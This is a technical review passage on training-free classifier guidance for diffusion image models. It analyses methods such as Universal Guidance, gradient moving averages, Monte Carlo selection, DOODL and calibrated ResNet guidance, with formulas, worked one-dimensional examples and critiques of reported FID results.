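The covariance describes how the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$ differ from each other. Multiplying by it strengthens the parts of $g$ along which those images vary and removes the parts along which they agree. For example, if all of them show a white wall, a gradient that would tint the wall drops out. This gives only partial protection against adversarial gradients, because a real denoiser approximates the ideal one. Shen and colleagues' run for "indigo bird" failed even though its gradient also went through the denoiser.

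The procedure needs much more memory than a noise-aware scorer. Ordinary sampling only runs the denoiser forwards, but differentiating through it requires storing every layer's intermediate results, which Vaeth and colleagues describe as a dramatic increase in memory use. Generators that run on latents also need a pass through the VAE decoder at every guided step, because the scorer takes pixels as input.

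### From Blended Diffusion to Universal Guidance

Vaeth and colleagues credit the idea of scoring a predicted clean image to Blended Diffusion, a 2022 method by Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried that edits part of a photograph to fit a text. However, Crowson's program had already given CLIP something close to $\hat x_0$ for the first half of sampling. *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) explains that Blended Diffusion replaces everything outside the chosen region with a noised copy of the original after each denoising step, so only the region changes. In *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Gleich and Schmidler (2026) instead credit diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) as the pioneering method. Chung and colleagues developed it for inverse problems, such as recovering a sharp picture from a blurred one.

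Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, wanted a procedure that would work with any differentiable network. They start from a loss $\ell$ that is low when the picture fits the target, and their method has three parts. Forward guidance is the basic procedure, written as a change to the predicted noise:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(\hat x_0)$$

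The strength $s(t)$ is a constant $w$ times $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Bansal and colleagues found that forward guidance sometimes produced realistic images that matched the target poorly. Increasing $w$ made sampling unstable because the image moved away from realistic pictures faster than the denoiser could correct it.

Backward guidance adds a stronger push. It looks for a change $\Delta$ to the predicted clean image that lowers $\ell(\hat x_0+\Delta)$, using a few steps of gradient descent from $\Delta=0$, and then corrects the predicted noise again:

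$$\tilde\varepsilon = \hat\varepsilon - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\Delta$$

By the formula for $\hat x_0$, this correction moves the predicted clean image by exactly $\Delta$. The search takes little compute because its gradient passes only through the scorer. But this also means the covariance no longer filters the gradient, and searching pixel space for changes that lower a network's loss is the usual way to make an adversarial example.

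The third part, which Bansal and colleagues call self-recurrence, repeats each step. After computing $x_{t-1}$, the sampler adds one step's worth of noise to return to level $t$, then guides and denoises again, for $k$ rounds in total. Without these repeats, the images often had artefacts, and no value of $w$ reliably gave both realism and a good match. Running time grows in proportion to $k$, so a run with $k=10$ takes ten times as many forward and backward passes through the denoiser as one with $k=1$.

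The settings for Stable Diffusion show how much tuning the method requires.

| Guiding network | Target | $w$ | Repeats $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | A caption | 10 | 8 |
| Segmentation network | A map of image regions | 400 | 10 |
| Face recognition network | A given person's face | 20,000 | 2 |
| Object detector | Objects in given places | 100 | 3 |
| CLIP | The style of a given picture | 6 | 6 |

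The largest $w$ is more than 3,000 times the smallest. Bansal and colleagues write that the method's limitations include its slow speed and the need to choose settings for each network.

Forward guidance was enough in all five of these cases. When the object detector guided an ImageNet diffusion model that takes no caption, forward guidance alone produced images with the wrong objects or with objects in the wrong places, until Bansal and colleagues added backward guidance. The evidence is all sample pictures, without FID, human ratings or success rates. In another experiment, which filled in missing parts of photographs, they took class guidance from Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier, applied directly to $x_t$. They did not compare it with a clean classifier on $\hat x_0$.

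de Lambilly, Baturin and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation*, adapted Universal Guidance to a diffusion model that generates crystals. Their targets are differentiable functions of the structure, such as the volume per atom. They suggest switching guidance off for the noisiest tenth of the steps if $\hat x_0$ is unreliable there, or guiding only at every few steps to save time. They also calculated what the repeats do. Repeating a step many times has roughly the effect of one larger step that averages the denoiser's prediction over nearby noisy images, but the amount of random noise grows too, so more repeats are not always better.

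### The score of an average

If $r(x_0)$ is the rating of a clean image, the exact guidance term and the one from the predicted clean image are

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_{x_t}\,r\big(\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]\big)$$

The exact term is an average of exponentiated ratings over every clean image that could have produced $x_t$. The approximation averages the images first and rates the result once. At high noise, this average image is blurry. Wallace and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "A kangaroo in a field", comparing Stable Diffusion's one-step estimates with its output after 50 steps. A scorer trained on photographs has probably not learned to rate such blurry images.

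In the one-dimensional example, the correct probability of the + class at a signal level of 0.01 and $x_t=-0.5$ is 0.475. The possible clean values lie near $+1$ or near $-1$ with almost equal probability, so their average, $\hat x_0$, is about $-0.051$. This average is more than nine standard deviations from both centres, so clean examples almost never fall near it. The clean-data classifier's log-odds there are $200\times(-0.051)\approx-10.2$, so it gives the + class a probability of about 0.00004.

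The gradient is also wrong. The derivative of $\hat x_0$ with respect to $x_t$ is about 0.102, so the gradient through the predicted clean image is $200\times0.102\approx20.3$, about 190 times the correct value of 0.106. Passing $x_t$ straight to the classifier gave a gradient of 200, so using $\hat x_0$ reduces the error by about a factor of ten at this point.

The same calculation at other noise levels, always with $x_t=-0.5$, shows when the approximation becomes good.

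| Signal level $\bar\alpha_t$ | Predicted clean value $\hat x_0$ | Correct gradient | Gradient through $\hat x_0$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.051 | 0.106 | 20.3 | 192 |
| 0.5 | −0.605 | 2.25 | 179 | 80 |
| 0.9 | −0.961 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 1.06 |

At a signal level of 0.9, nearly all the possible clean values belong to the − class. Their average is typical of that class, and the classifier's log-probability is almost linear over their range, so scoring the average gives nearly the right gradient. At a signal level of 0.5, the clean value still has about a 20% chance of belonging to the + class, and scoring the average gives a gradient 80 times too large.

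At $x_t=+0.5$ and a signal level of 0.01, the gradient is too small instead. Here $\hat x_0$ is $+0.051$, and the classifier gives the + class a probability close to 1, although the true probability is only 0.525. The gradient is therefore about 0.0008, when it should be 0.096. So guidance through $\hat x_0$ is far too strong when the average is slightly on the wrong side and almost vanishes when it is slightly on the right side.

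With more classes, the average can also fall close to the wrong class. Gleich and Schmidler show this with eight clusters of points arranged in a ring. At high noise, the average lies in the empty centre. At moderate noise, two clusters remain plausible, and in their example the average falls close to the one that is not the target. The approximation can also fail for strict conditions, which an image either meets or does not. If few images meet the condition, the average of many images probably won't, so the approximation gives a probability of zero to something that is merely rare.

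*Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves the formula for the exact guidance term. It also shows that earlier methods for steering with a rating, including work it cites by Chung and colleagues, are inexact, meaning their samples are not guaranteed to follow the reweighted collection.

Their solution is to train a network $f(x_t,t)$ on noisy examples, with the ratings of the clean originals as labels. For $K$ clean examples, each noised to the same step, the loss is

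$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{r(x_0^{(i)})}\,\log\frac{e^{f(x_t^{(i)},t)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x_t^{(j)},t)}}$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the $f$ that minimizes the loss has exactly the correct gradient for any $K>1$. The loss is therefore an exact counterpart to the preference losses of the recent reward models. The exponentials can differ enormously between examples, so Lu and colleagues divide them by their sum within the batch, which makes training more stable but adds a bias that shrinks as $K$ grows. On ImageNet, the method performed almost as well as ordinary classifier guidance. It removes the error of scoring an average, but it requires training a noise-aware scorer, which $\hat x_0$ guidance was meant to avoid.

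### Why the gradients stay unsteady

The one-dimensional classifier is perfect on clean data, so its error comes entirely from scoring an average. A real classifier behaves less regularly. Vaeth and colleagues (2025) measured which problems are fixed by scoring the predicted clean image and which remain. As in GradCheck, they trained one MobileNet classifier on clean images and one on noised images. This time the classifiers detect the label "female" in 64×64-pixel images from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photos. The diffusion model has 400 steps.

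The clean-trained classifier fell to chance on $x_t$ within the first quarter of the steps. The noise there has a weight of at most 0.48 and the image at least 0.88, so a person could probably still recognise many of the faces. When the same classifier was given $\hat x_0$ instead, its accuracy stayed high across the noisy images.

To study stability, Vaeth and colleagues took one clean image and one noise pattern and produced the noisy versions at two neighbouring steps. The two pictures are nearly the same, so a steady classifier should respond to them in nearly the same way. They measured the change in the classifier's raw outputs $f$ and the change in its gradients, each relative to the change in the picture:

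$$S_l=\frac{\lVert f(x_t)-f(x_{t-1})\rVert}{\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert},\qquad S_g=\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x_t)-\nabla f(x_{t-1})\rVert}{\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Both values were much higher for the clean-trained classifier on $x_t$ than for the noise-trained one. Giving the clean-trained classifier $\hat x_0$ instead reduced $S_g$ substantially, but its gradients were still less stable than those of the noise-trained classifier.

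A classifier can be accurate and still give unsteady guidance, because guidance depends on the classifier's gradient. Training on clean images does little to constrain that gradient on a blurred average, and the blur changes from step to step. The gradient also passes through the denoiser, which can add its own errors. Vaeth and colleagues don't separate these causes, but they point out that each step computes its guidance from scratch, so nothing keeps the direction similar to the previous one.

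$S_g$ is an imperfect measure of how steady a gradient's direction is because it also depends on the gradient's length. A classifier whose gradients are all ten times longer has an $S_g$ ten times higher even if their directions are equally steady, and a gradient that is always zero would get a perfect score. The cosine similarity in GradCheck does not have this problem.

### The moving average

To steady the direction, Vaeth and colleagues replaced each gradient with an exponential moving average:

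$$\nu_t = \beta\,\nu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g$$

Here $\nu_{t-1}$ is the average from the previous sampling step. With $\beta=0.99$, the average covers roughly the last 100 gradients. Averaging made the clean-trained classifier's gradients as stable as the noise-trained one's, especially in the less noisy half of the steps. ADAM, which had helped in GradCheck, was less suitable here because it divides by the typical size of recent gradients, which amplified differences between neighbouring steps at high noise.

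The gradient average starts at zero, and Vaeth and colleagues deliberately leave out the usual correction for that. With a constant gradient, guidance would reach 10% of its full strength after 10 steps and 63% after 100. Guidance is therefore weakest at the start of sampling, when the correct gradient is also close to zero and the error from scoring an average image is largest. Some of the improvement may come from this gradual start rather than from steadier gradient directions. The experiments don't test the two separately.

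They then generated 50,176 images per setup, compared with 64 in GradCheck. This time, guidance by the clean-trained classifier on $x_t$ failed completely, because its pushes were so large that the sampler produced no usable images. GradCheck had rescaled every gradient to a fixed length, which would have prevented this kind of failure.

On CelebA, the clean-trained classifier with $\hat x_0$ and $\beta=0.99$ reached a class-conditional FID of 13.9 at a guidance scale of 150, the best of all the setups and better than that of the unmodified noise-trained classifier. Its ordinary FID was 29.37. Its advantage over the noise-trained classifier suggests that a clean scorer can guide well if its gradients are steady enough. The paper does not show how much of this advantage would remain if the noise-trained classifier also had a moving average.

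On SportBalls, now with three kinds of ball, guidance raised the share of images that the guiding classifier labelled as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1%. Class-conditional FID fell from 155.2 to 18.5. Ordinary FID rose from 54.4 to 69.6, as expected when the generated images show mostly one kind of ball and the real ones show all three.

The last test used 256×256-pixel face images from CelebA-HQ and a pretrained diffusion model from Ho and colleagues. The guiding classifier assigned more than 99% of the guided images to the target class "female". Class-conditional FID fell by 7.52 and ordinary FID rose by 5.1, both measured on only 1,024 images. The method therefore works with a diffusion model that somebody else trained, but this test did not compare it with a noise-trained classifier. Vaeth and colleagues describe the male faces as slightly altered towards features the guiding classifier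 associates with the female class, so the classifier may have labelled some faces female that a person would still call male.

### Several possible images instead of one

With a moving average, the scorer still receives the average of the possible clean images. Loss-guided diffusion (LGD; Song et al., 2023) instead draws several candidates from a Gaussian centred on $\hat x_0$, scores each one, and averages over the scores. This takes more passes through the scorer but no more through the denoiser.

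In the one-dimensional example, a Gaussian with the right spread (a standard deviation of about 1) gives the + class an average probability of 0.48, close to the correct 0.475. The gradient is about 0.084, only a fifth below the correct 0.106. But this accuracy requires many candidates, because the classifier's output changes only for values between roughly $-0.03$ and $+0.03$, and about one candidate in 40 falls there. With ten candidates, the gradient would be close to zero in about four steps out of five and far too large in most of the others.

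Gleich and Schmidler object that a single Gaussian can't represent several separate groups of possible images. In the ring example, many of the Gaussian's candidates would fall in the empty centre, where the scorer's ratings mean little. In 2024, Ye and colleagues proposed training-free guidance (TFG), which unifies LGD's candidates, Universal Guidance's repeats and search steps, and related methods in one framework with seven settings. TFG smooths the score by averaging the scorer over Gaussian-perturbed copies of $\hat x_0$, so it has the same limitation. Shen and colleagues had rejected this kind of averaging as impractical for images.

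Gleich and Schmidler avoid the Gaussian and use finished images. Their sampler runs several images in parallel, and at a few chosen steps it

1. completes each partly denoised image several times with fresh random noise,
2. gives the finished pictures to the classifier and averages the probabilities of the target class,
3. keeps or copies the partly denoised images at random, with those that have risen most in probability most likely to survive.

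The average in the second step estimates $p(y\mid x_t)$ without the bias of a single estimate, because each completion is a draw from the possible clean images as the diffusion model represents them. The classifier receives only finished images. To limit computation, most completions use a few large denoising steps, and a small number of paired runs correct for the difference between large and small steps. The program sets the corrected estimate to zero when it falls below zero, which adds a small bias.

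The method does not differentiate these estimates because doing so would take too much memory and be numerically unstable. On CIFAR-10, it runs 16 images in parallel without gradients and makes selections at four of the 100 steps. On ImageNet, where unguided sampling would rarely produce the target class, it starts from TFG's gradient and makes one selection among four images.

| Dataset | Method | Images in the target class | FID |
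|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TFG-1 | 52.0% | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TFG-4 | 77.1% | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo selection | 95.6% | 46.3 |
| ImageNet, 6 classes | TFG-1 | 20.2% | 231.9 |
| ImageNet, 6 classes | Monte Carlo selection | 58.3% | 182.3 |

The gains are large but require a lot of computing time. A fairer test on ImageNet gave TFG-1 the same computing time as the Monte Carlo method, enough for four to eight attempts, and counted a success if any attempt produced the target class. TFG-1 succeeded in 67.7% of runs on average, compared with 61.3% for the Monte Carlo method. The Monte Carlo method was ahead only for the two classes where TFG-1 did worst, hamsters (by 1.3 percentage points, well within the error) and tandem bicycles (by 12.6 points). Gleich and Schmidler could not reproduce TFG's published accuracy with its released code, so the comparison may understate TFG's performance.

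A test on CelebA-HQ gives clearer evidence about the error itself. The task was to generate faces of a given age group and gender, and separate classifiers judged the results. The earlier Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS) also selects among parallel images, but it weights them by the score of $\hat x_0$, and it reached 56.4% accuracy. The Monte Carlo method reached 85.7% with the same gradient guidance (DPS) and number of parallel images, so most of the difference probably comes from averaging scores instead of scoring the average. It also took less time, at 115 seconds per successful result compared with 376 for TDS. TFG alone reached 79.3% and needed only 6.5 seconds, so the Monte Carlo method's extra accuracy is hard to justify on a task that a fast method already handles well.

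### Through the whole sampling run

Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents (DOODL), by Wallace and colleagues, avoids the one-step estimate. Its sampler adds no fresh noise, so each starting noise leads to exactly one finished image. DOODL generates that image, scores it, and differentiates the score through all the sampling steps back to the starting noise. It then uses the gradient to change the noise slightly and generates the image again. The scorer therefore always receives a finished image, and the gradient is computed for the image the sampler actually produces.

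Storing all the intermediate results for a typical 50-step run of a state-of-the-art model would take nearly a terabyte of memory. Recomputing them would save memory, but each backward pass would need about 50 times as much computation. Wallace and colleagues use EDICT, an exactly reversible version of the sampler that runs two coupled copies of the image. The backward pass reconstructs each earlier state from the later one, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The method is still slow because every update of the noise takes a complete generation and a backward pass through it.

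DOODL also guards against exploiting the scorer by scoring 16 random crops of the image, limiting the size of each update, and rescaling the noise to its original length so that it stays typical of the diffusion model's input.

Wallace and colleagues compared DOODL with guidance through $\hat x_0$ in tests with Stable Diffusion. With CLIP as the guide, DOODL raised the CLIP score by 3.1% and 2.6% on two sets of difficult prompts, and on the harder set human raters judged its images to match the prompt 6% more often. They also used classifiers for birds, dogs and aircraft to generate types that Stable Diffusion rarely gets right. The table shows the change in per-class FID relative to unguided images, with negative values indicating improvement.

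| Dataset | DOODL | Guidance through $\hat x_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −3.2% | +6.1% |
| Dogs | −5.3% | +0.27% |
| Aircraft | −0.4% | +13.7% |

Guidance through $\hat x_0$ made the images worse on every dataset, though only slightly on dogs. DOODL's improvements were small, and the FID values are uncertain because there were only four images per class. The difference between the two methods was clearer when the target was a photograph of a particular dog. Most raters agreed that the image showed the same dog in the requested scene for 14% of DOODL's images, compared with 1% of those guided through $\hat x_0$ and 2% of unguided ones.

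When the scorer measured how attractive images were, raters preferred DOODL's version in 48% of 128 comparisons and the version guided through $\hat x_0$ in 45%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the aesthetic scorer rewards strong colours and contrast, which don't require a precise gradient. They also note that DOODL distorts content more often.

DOODL searches for one starting noise whose image scores highly, so it does not sample from the reweighted collection. The longer it searches, the more it resembles an ordinary optimiser working against the scorer, so its gradient can be exact and still be adversarial.

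### Diffusion models that output the clean image

The formula for $\hat x_0$ also multiplies any error in the predicted noise by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, because it divides by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. This factor is about 10 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, and 3.4 at step 500 of Ho and colleagues' schedule. Some recent diffusion models instead predict the clean image directly, or a velocity, which is the difference between the clean image and the noise.

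Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, compared noise, velocity and clean-image prediction. They write the noisy image as $t$ times the clean image plus $1-t$ times the noise. If the network's error is $\delta$, the error in the predicted clean image is $\frac{1-t}{t}\,\delta$ for noise prediction, $(1-t)\,\delta$ for velocity prediction and $\delta$ for clean-image prediction. At $t=0.1$, the factors are 9, 0.9 and 1.

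These factors don't prove that one kind of model is better, because $\delta$ measures something different in each case. Three ideal networks would all give the same average image, and the factors would cancel the differences between their $\delta$ values. The argument for clean-image prediction depends on the errors real networks make. Lee and Lee cite earlier work in which the error in predicted noise grows with the number of pixel values, while the error in predicted images grows with the much smaller number of ways real images vary. Even a perfect clean-image predictor would return $-0.051$ in the one-dimensional example and a gradient 190 times too large.

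Their experiment uses artificial data on two crossed lines, placed in a space of up to 512 dimensions. They trained otherwise identical small networks to predict the clean image, the velocity or the noise, and applied the same strong guidance to each. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of the samples from clean-image prediction stayed close to the lines, compared with 21.5% for velocity prediction and 0.5% for noise prediction. The definition of "close" would include 95% of real data points. The networks' hidden layers have only 256 units, which may make it especially hard to reproduce 512 independent noise values, so the gap could be smaller with wider networks.

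They then guided large ImageNet models towards 143 bird species and evaluated the results with a different classifier. At a matched accuracy of about 26.6%, the FID between the guided images and real birds of the target species was 32.9 for JiT-H, which predicts the clean image, 34.7 for SiT, which predicts velocity, and 38.1 for DiT, which predicts noise. With stronger guidance, DiT reached a higher accuracy than JiT-H (29.6% against 26.0%) but still had a worse FID (36.7 against 30.6). Its images also repeated a few poses and dark backgrounds. Lee and Lee consider this a sign that DiT scored well with the classifier by producing a narrow set of patterns.

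Accuracy is low for all the models. The models already receive the broader ImageNet class, such as "hummingbird", and 30 such classes cover the 143 species. If unguided images were spread evenly over the species in each class, about 21% would show the right species. The results are therefore better evidence of how much guidance damages the images than of how well it works.

Two comparisons come closest to isolating the effect of the prediction target. DiT and SiT have the same architecture, size and latent space, and predicting velocity instead of noise improved FID by 3.4 points. PixelFlow and JiT-H both work directly on pixels, but PixelFlow predicts velocity and JiT-H predicts the clean image. PixelFlow's FID improved from 44.1 to 36.2 with moderate guidance but rose to 47.7 with strong guidance, while JiT-H's FID kept falling. The two models also differ in architecture and size, so clean-image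 prediction may not account for all of the difference. The ordering was the same on 34 butterfly species and with two other guidance methods, LGD and FreeDoM.

The differences were smaller when Lee and Lee guided the models towards a painting style. At the strongest setting for DiT, a separate classifier recognised the original subject in only 1.5% of its images, down from 89% without style guidance. The figure for JiT-H at the same nominal strength was 80%, although its style match was weaker. SiT was about as good as JiT-H at moderate strengths and fell behind only when the guidance was strong.

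## Does training on noise give better guidance than an off-the-shelf scorer?

Few of the experiments with predicted clean images included a scorer trained on noise. Vaeth and colleagues included one in their test on celebrity faces, where a classifier trained on clean images, with a moving average, beat it. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, makes a similar comparison on ImageNet.

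### Two classifiers on one diffusion model

The diffusion model and the noise-trained classifier are both Dhariwal and Nichol's. The diffusion model generates 128×128-pixel images and takes the class label as an input. The off-the-shelf classifier is a ResNet from the PyTorch library, trained on clean ImageNet photographs. For each setup, the team generated 10,000 images, using 250 steps per image.

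| Guiding classifier | FID |
|---|---|
| Noise-trained, given $x_t$ | 8.27 |
| ResNet, given $x_t$ | 8.61 |
| ResNet, given $\hat x_0$ | 7.17 |
| ResNet for the first 200 steps, noise-trained for the last 50 | 6.94 |
| ResNet, given $\hat x_0$, with three changes | 5.19 |

Ma and colleagues take the gradient with respect to $\hat x_0$ and add it to the sampling step without passing it back through the denoiser. This saves memory and time, but the covariance never filters the gradient. They also tried the repeated steps of Universal Guidance, which barely improved FID, from 7.17 with one round per step to 7.06 with two and 7.14 with three. Three rounds lengthened the run from 14.1 to 18.0 GPU hours.

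The FID of 8.27 for the noise-trained classifier probably understates its performance. Dhariwal and Nichol reported 2.97 for the same classifier and diffusion model with 50,000 images. FID tends to be higher with fewer images, so we should expect some gap, but the gap between 10,000 and 50,000 images is 5.3 for this classifier, compared with 2.8 (5.19 and 2.36) for the ResNet with all three changes.

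Without guidance, the same diffusion model has an FID of 5.91 with 50,000 images, so it would score about 8.7 with the smaller sample if that sample usually adds about 2.8 to FID. The noise-trained classifier would then have lowered FID by only half a point, although Dhariwal and Nichol had halved FID with it. A badly chosen guidance scale could explain this, but Ma and colleagues don't state the scale.

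A later test supports this suspicion. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, also generated 10,000 images in 250 steps and averaged FID over three runs. They got 6.15 with the noise-trained classifier and 5.34 with Ma and colleagues' modified ResNet. The second figure is close to the original 5.19, so the two evaluations seem comparable. If we replace 8.27 with 6.15, the noise-trained classifier beats the plain ResNet on $\hat x_0$ (7.17) and loses only to the modified ResNet.

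### Calibration as a stand-in for the gradient

Ma and colleagues explain their results by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_t = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

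If the classifier's average confidence in a bin is 90% and 60% of its predictions there are right, that bin contributes a gap of 0.3, weighted by its share of the predictions. Ma and colleagues compute the error at each sampling step on the sampler's current images, then average over the steps.

They use calibration because the true gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$ is unknown for photographs, so a classifier's gradient error can't be measured directly. They link calibration to gradient error through their Proposition 4.1, which states that if a density estimate converges to the true density as the data grow, the gradient of its logarithm converges too, provided the estimate stays smooth.

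The smoothness condition rules out small, rapid ripples that barely change a classifier's loss but make its gradient inaccurate. Suppose we add a ripple $a\sin(\omega x)$ to the correct function. The values are wrong by at most $a$, but the slope can be wrong by $a\omega$, which is large when $\omega$ is large. The second derivative of the ripple reaches $a\omega^2$. For functions with two derivatives, the inequality used in the proof bounds the slope error by roughly the square root of the product of the value error and the second derivative. For the ripple this gives $\sqrt{a\cdot a\omega^2}=a\omega$, which equals the slope error. If we cap the second derivative, making the value error 100 times smaller makes the bound on the slope error about 10 times smaller.

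The proposition supports ECE less than it seems to, because it assumes that the estimate approaches the truth for every image, and calibration requires much less. A classifier that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1% for every picture is right 0.1% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Its gradient is also zero, so it provides no guidance. The proof also needs a stronger smoothness condition than the stated one, which requires more than one derivative. One step works only if the number of derivatives exceeds half the number of pixel values (24,576 for a 128×128 colour image).

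The direct evidence consists of a few comparisons. The noise-trained classifier had an average ECE of 0.51, the ResNet 0.35 and the combination of the two 0.28, and FID fell in the same order. But the noise-trained classifier's FID is the doubtful 8.27. The paper also gives ECEs of 0.35, 0.28 and 0.34 in three tables for what appears to be the same ResNet setup.

### Better at low noise, worse at high noise

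The noise-trained classifier was better calibrated than the ResNet in the last 50 of the 250 steps, but worse calibrated in the noisier steps before that. Step 50 of 250 corresponds to step 200 of 1,000, where the image has a weight of 0.81 and the noise 0.58 in Ho and colleagues' schedule. Ma and colleagues conclude that training on very noisy images does not improve the classifier's guidance.

This is surprising, because a well-trained noise-aware classifier should be calibrated on heavily noised photographs too. One possible explanation is that Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier had overfitted despite the random crops in its training, since overfitted classifiers tend to be overconfident on new images.

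The way Ma and colleagues measured ECE may also play a part. They used images from the sampler, whose only available label is the class the sampler was asked to produce. Guidance makes that class more likely than it would be for an ordinary noised photograph that looks the same, so a classifier with exactly the right probabilities for noised photographs would seem underconfident. ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, because it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy.

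A low ECE at high noise also doesn't mean that the classifier recognises anything. The paper compares the ResNet's ECE on $x_t$ and on the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ at several steps. At step 40 it was 0.46 on $x_t$ and 0.28 on $\hat x_0$. At step 80 the ECE on $x_t$ had fallen to 0.31, close to the 0.33 on $\hat x_0$, although the noise in $x_t$ then has a weight of about 0.8. The ResNet had more likely become unsure of everything than better at reading noisy images, and a classifier that is usually wrong has a low ECE if its confidence is also low.

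The combined classifier in the first table was meant to use each network where it is better calibrated, but it improved FID only from 7.17 to 6.94. This may be partly because the sampler multiplies guidance by each step's variance, and the last 50 steps account for only about 4% of the variance summed over the run.

### The three changes to the ResNet

The first change is to the ResNet's activation function. ReLU, the standard choice, leaves positive numbers as they are and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues replaced it with Softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, whose slope rises gradually, and more so when $\beta$ is smaller. The ResNet keeps its weights, so the change needs no training.

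| Activation | ECE | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.34 | 7.17 |
| Softplus, $\beta=8$ | 0.31 | 6.99 |
| Softplus, $\beta=5$ | 0.26 | 6.89 |
| Softplus, $\beta=4$ | 0.21 | 6.73 |
| Softplus, $\beta=3$ | 0.07 | 6.61 |

The calibration error fell by about four-fifths, while FID fell by only 8%. Calibration may matter, but most of the improvement from 7.17 to 5.19 had other causes.

The largest gain came from changing what the sampler differentiates. A classifier has a raw output $f_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$, and the log-probability of the target class is $f_y-\log\sum_i e^{f_i}$. Ma and colleagues give the two parts separate weights, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

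$$\tau_1 f_y(x) - \log\sum_i e^{\tau_2 f_i(x)}$$

The gradient of this expression is $\tau_1\nabla f_y-\tau_2\sum_i p_{\tau_2}(i\mid x)\,\nabla f_i$, where $p_{\tau_2}$ are the class probabilities computed from the logits multiplied by $\tau_2$. With both weights at 1, this is ordinary guidance, and the gradient disappears as the classifier becomes certain of class $y$ because the sum approaches $\nabla f_y$. If $\tau_2$ is lowered to 0.5, the gradient approaches half of $\nabla f_y$ instead. In Ma and colleagues' pictures of the gradient, the outline of a dog faded over the last 50 steps with ordinary guidance and became clearer with $\tau_2=0.5$. FID fell from 6.20 at $\tau_2=1$ to 5.27 at 0.5, and was 5.30 at 0.3.

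The justification given for using $f_y$ is that it can be read as the logarithm of the joint density of image and class, up to a constant. The gradient of that density points towards typical members of the class, while the gradient of the class probability only points away from the other classes. In the one-dimensional example, a clean value of 3 lies far beyond the centre of the + class at 1. The classifier gives the + class a probability of 1 there, so its gradient is zero. The gradient of the joint log-density is $-200$, which points back to the centre.

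But the joint gradient is the sum of $\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$ and $\nabla\log p(x)$, and the denoiser already supplies the second term. Under Bayes' rule, the new weights therefore count the data density more than once. This concentrates samples on typical images, much as a guidance scale above the correct one does. The weighted expression is also no longer a probability, so calibration can't explain why it works.

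Another difficulty is that training doesn't determine the gradients of the logits. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* by Kawar, Ganz and Elad proves this by adding the same function $g(x)$ to all the logits, which leaves every probability and the training loss unchanged. The paper uses this as an argument against ordinary classifier guidance, but there $g$ cancels out of the log-probability and does no harm. With $\tau_1=1$ and $\tau_2=0.5$, however, half of $\nabla g$ remains in the guidance. The improvement in FID therefore depends on the ResNet's logits having useful gradients that its loss did not require.

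The third change is to the schedule. In place of the step's variance, written $\sigma_t$ here, Ma and colleagues multiply the gradient by

$$\gamma_t = \sigma_t + \gamma\,\sigma_T\sin(\pi t/T)$$

The added sine term is zero at the start and end and largest in the middle. Ma and colleagues wanted to make more use of the ResNet in the noisier steps, where it was better calibrated than the noise-trained classifier. FID fell from 5.57 without the sine term to 5.24 at $\gamma=0.3$, then rose to 5.38 at $\gamma=0.4$. At $\gamma=0.3$, guidance is about 60% stronger halfway through and about 38% stronger summed over the run. Part of the gain could therefore come from stronger guidance rather than its timing, and Ma and colleagues don't report a run with the ordinary schedule at a higher scale to match.

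The separate tables are consistent with each other if Softplus lowered FID from 7.17 to 6.61, the weighting then lowered it to 5.57, and the schedule lowered it to 5.24. In that case, the weighting contributed about half of the improvement.

### Larger samples and other diffusion models

With 50,000 images, the modified ResNet-50 reached an FID of 2.36 and the larger ResNet-101 reached 2.19. Ma and colleagues compare these with 2.97 for the noise-trained classifier and 2.43 for classifier-free guidance, which they apparently took from the original papers. The classifier-free figure comes from Ho and Salimans' own diffusion model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guidance method.

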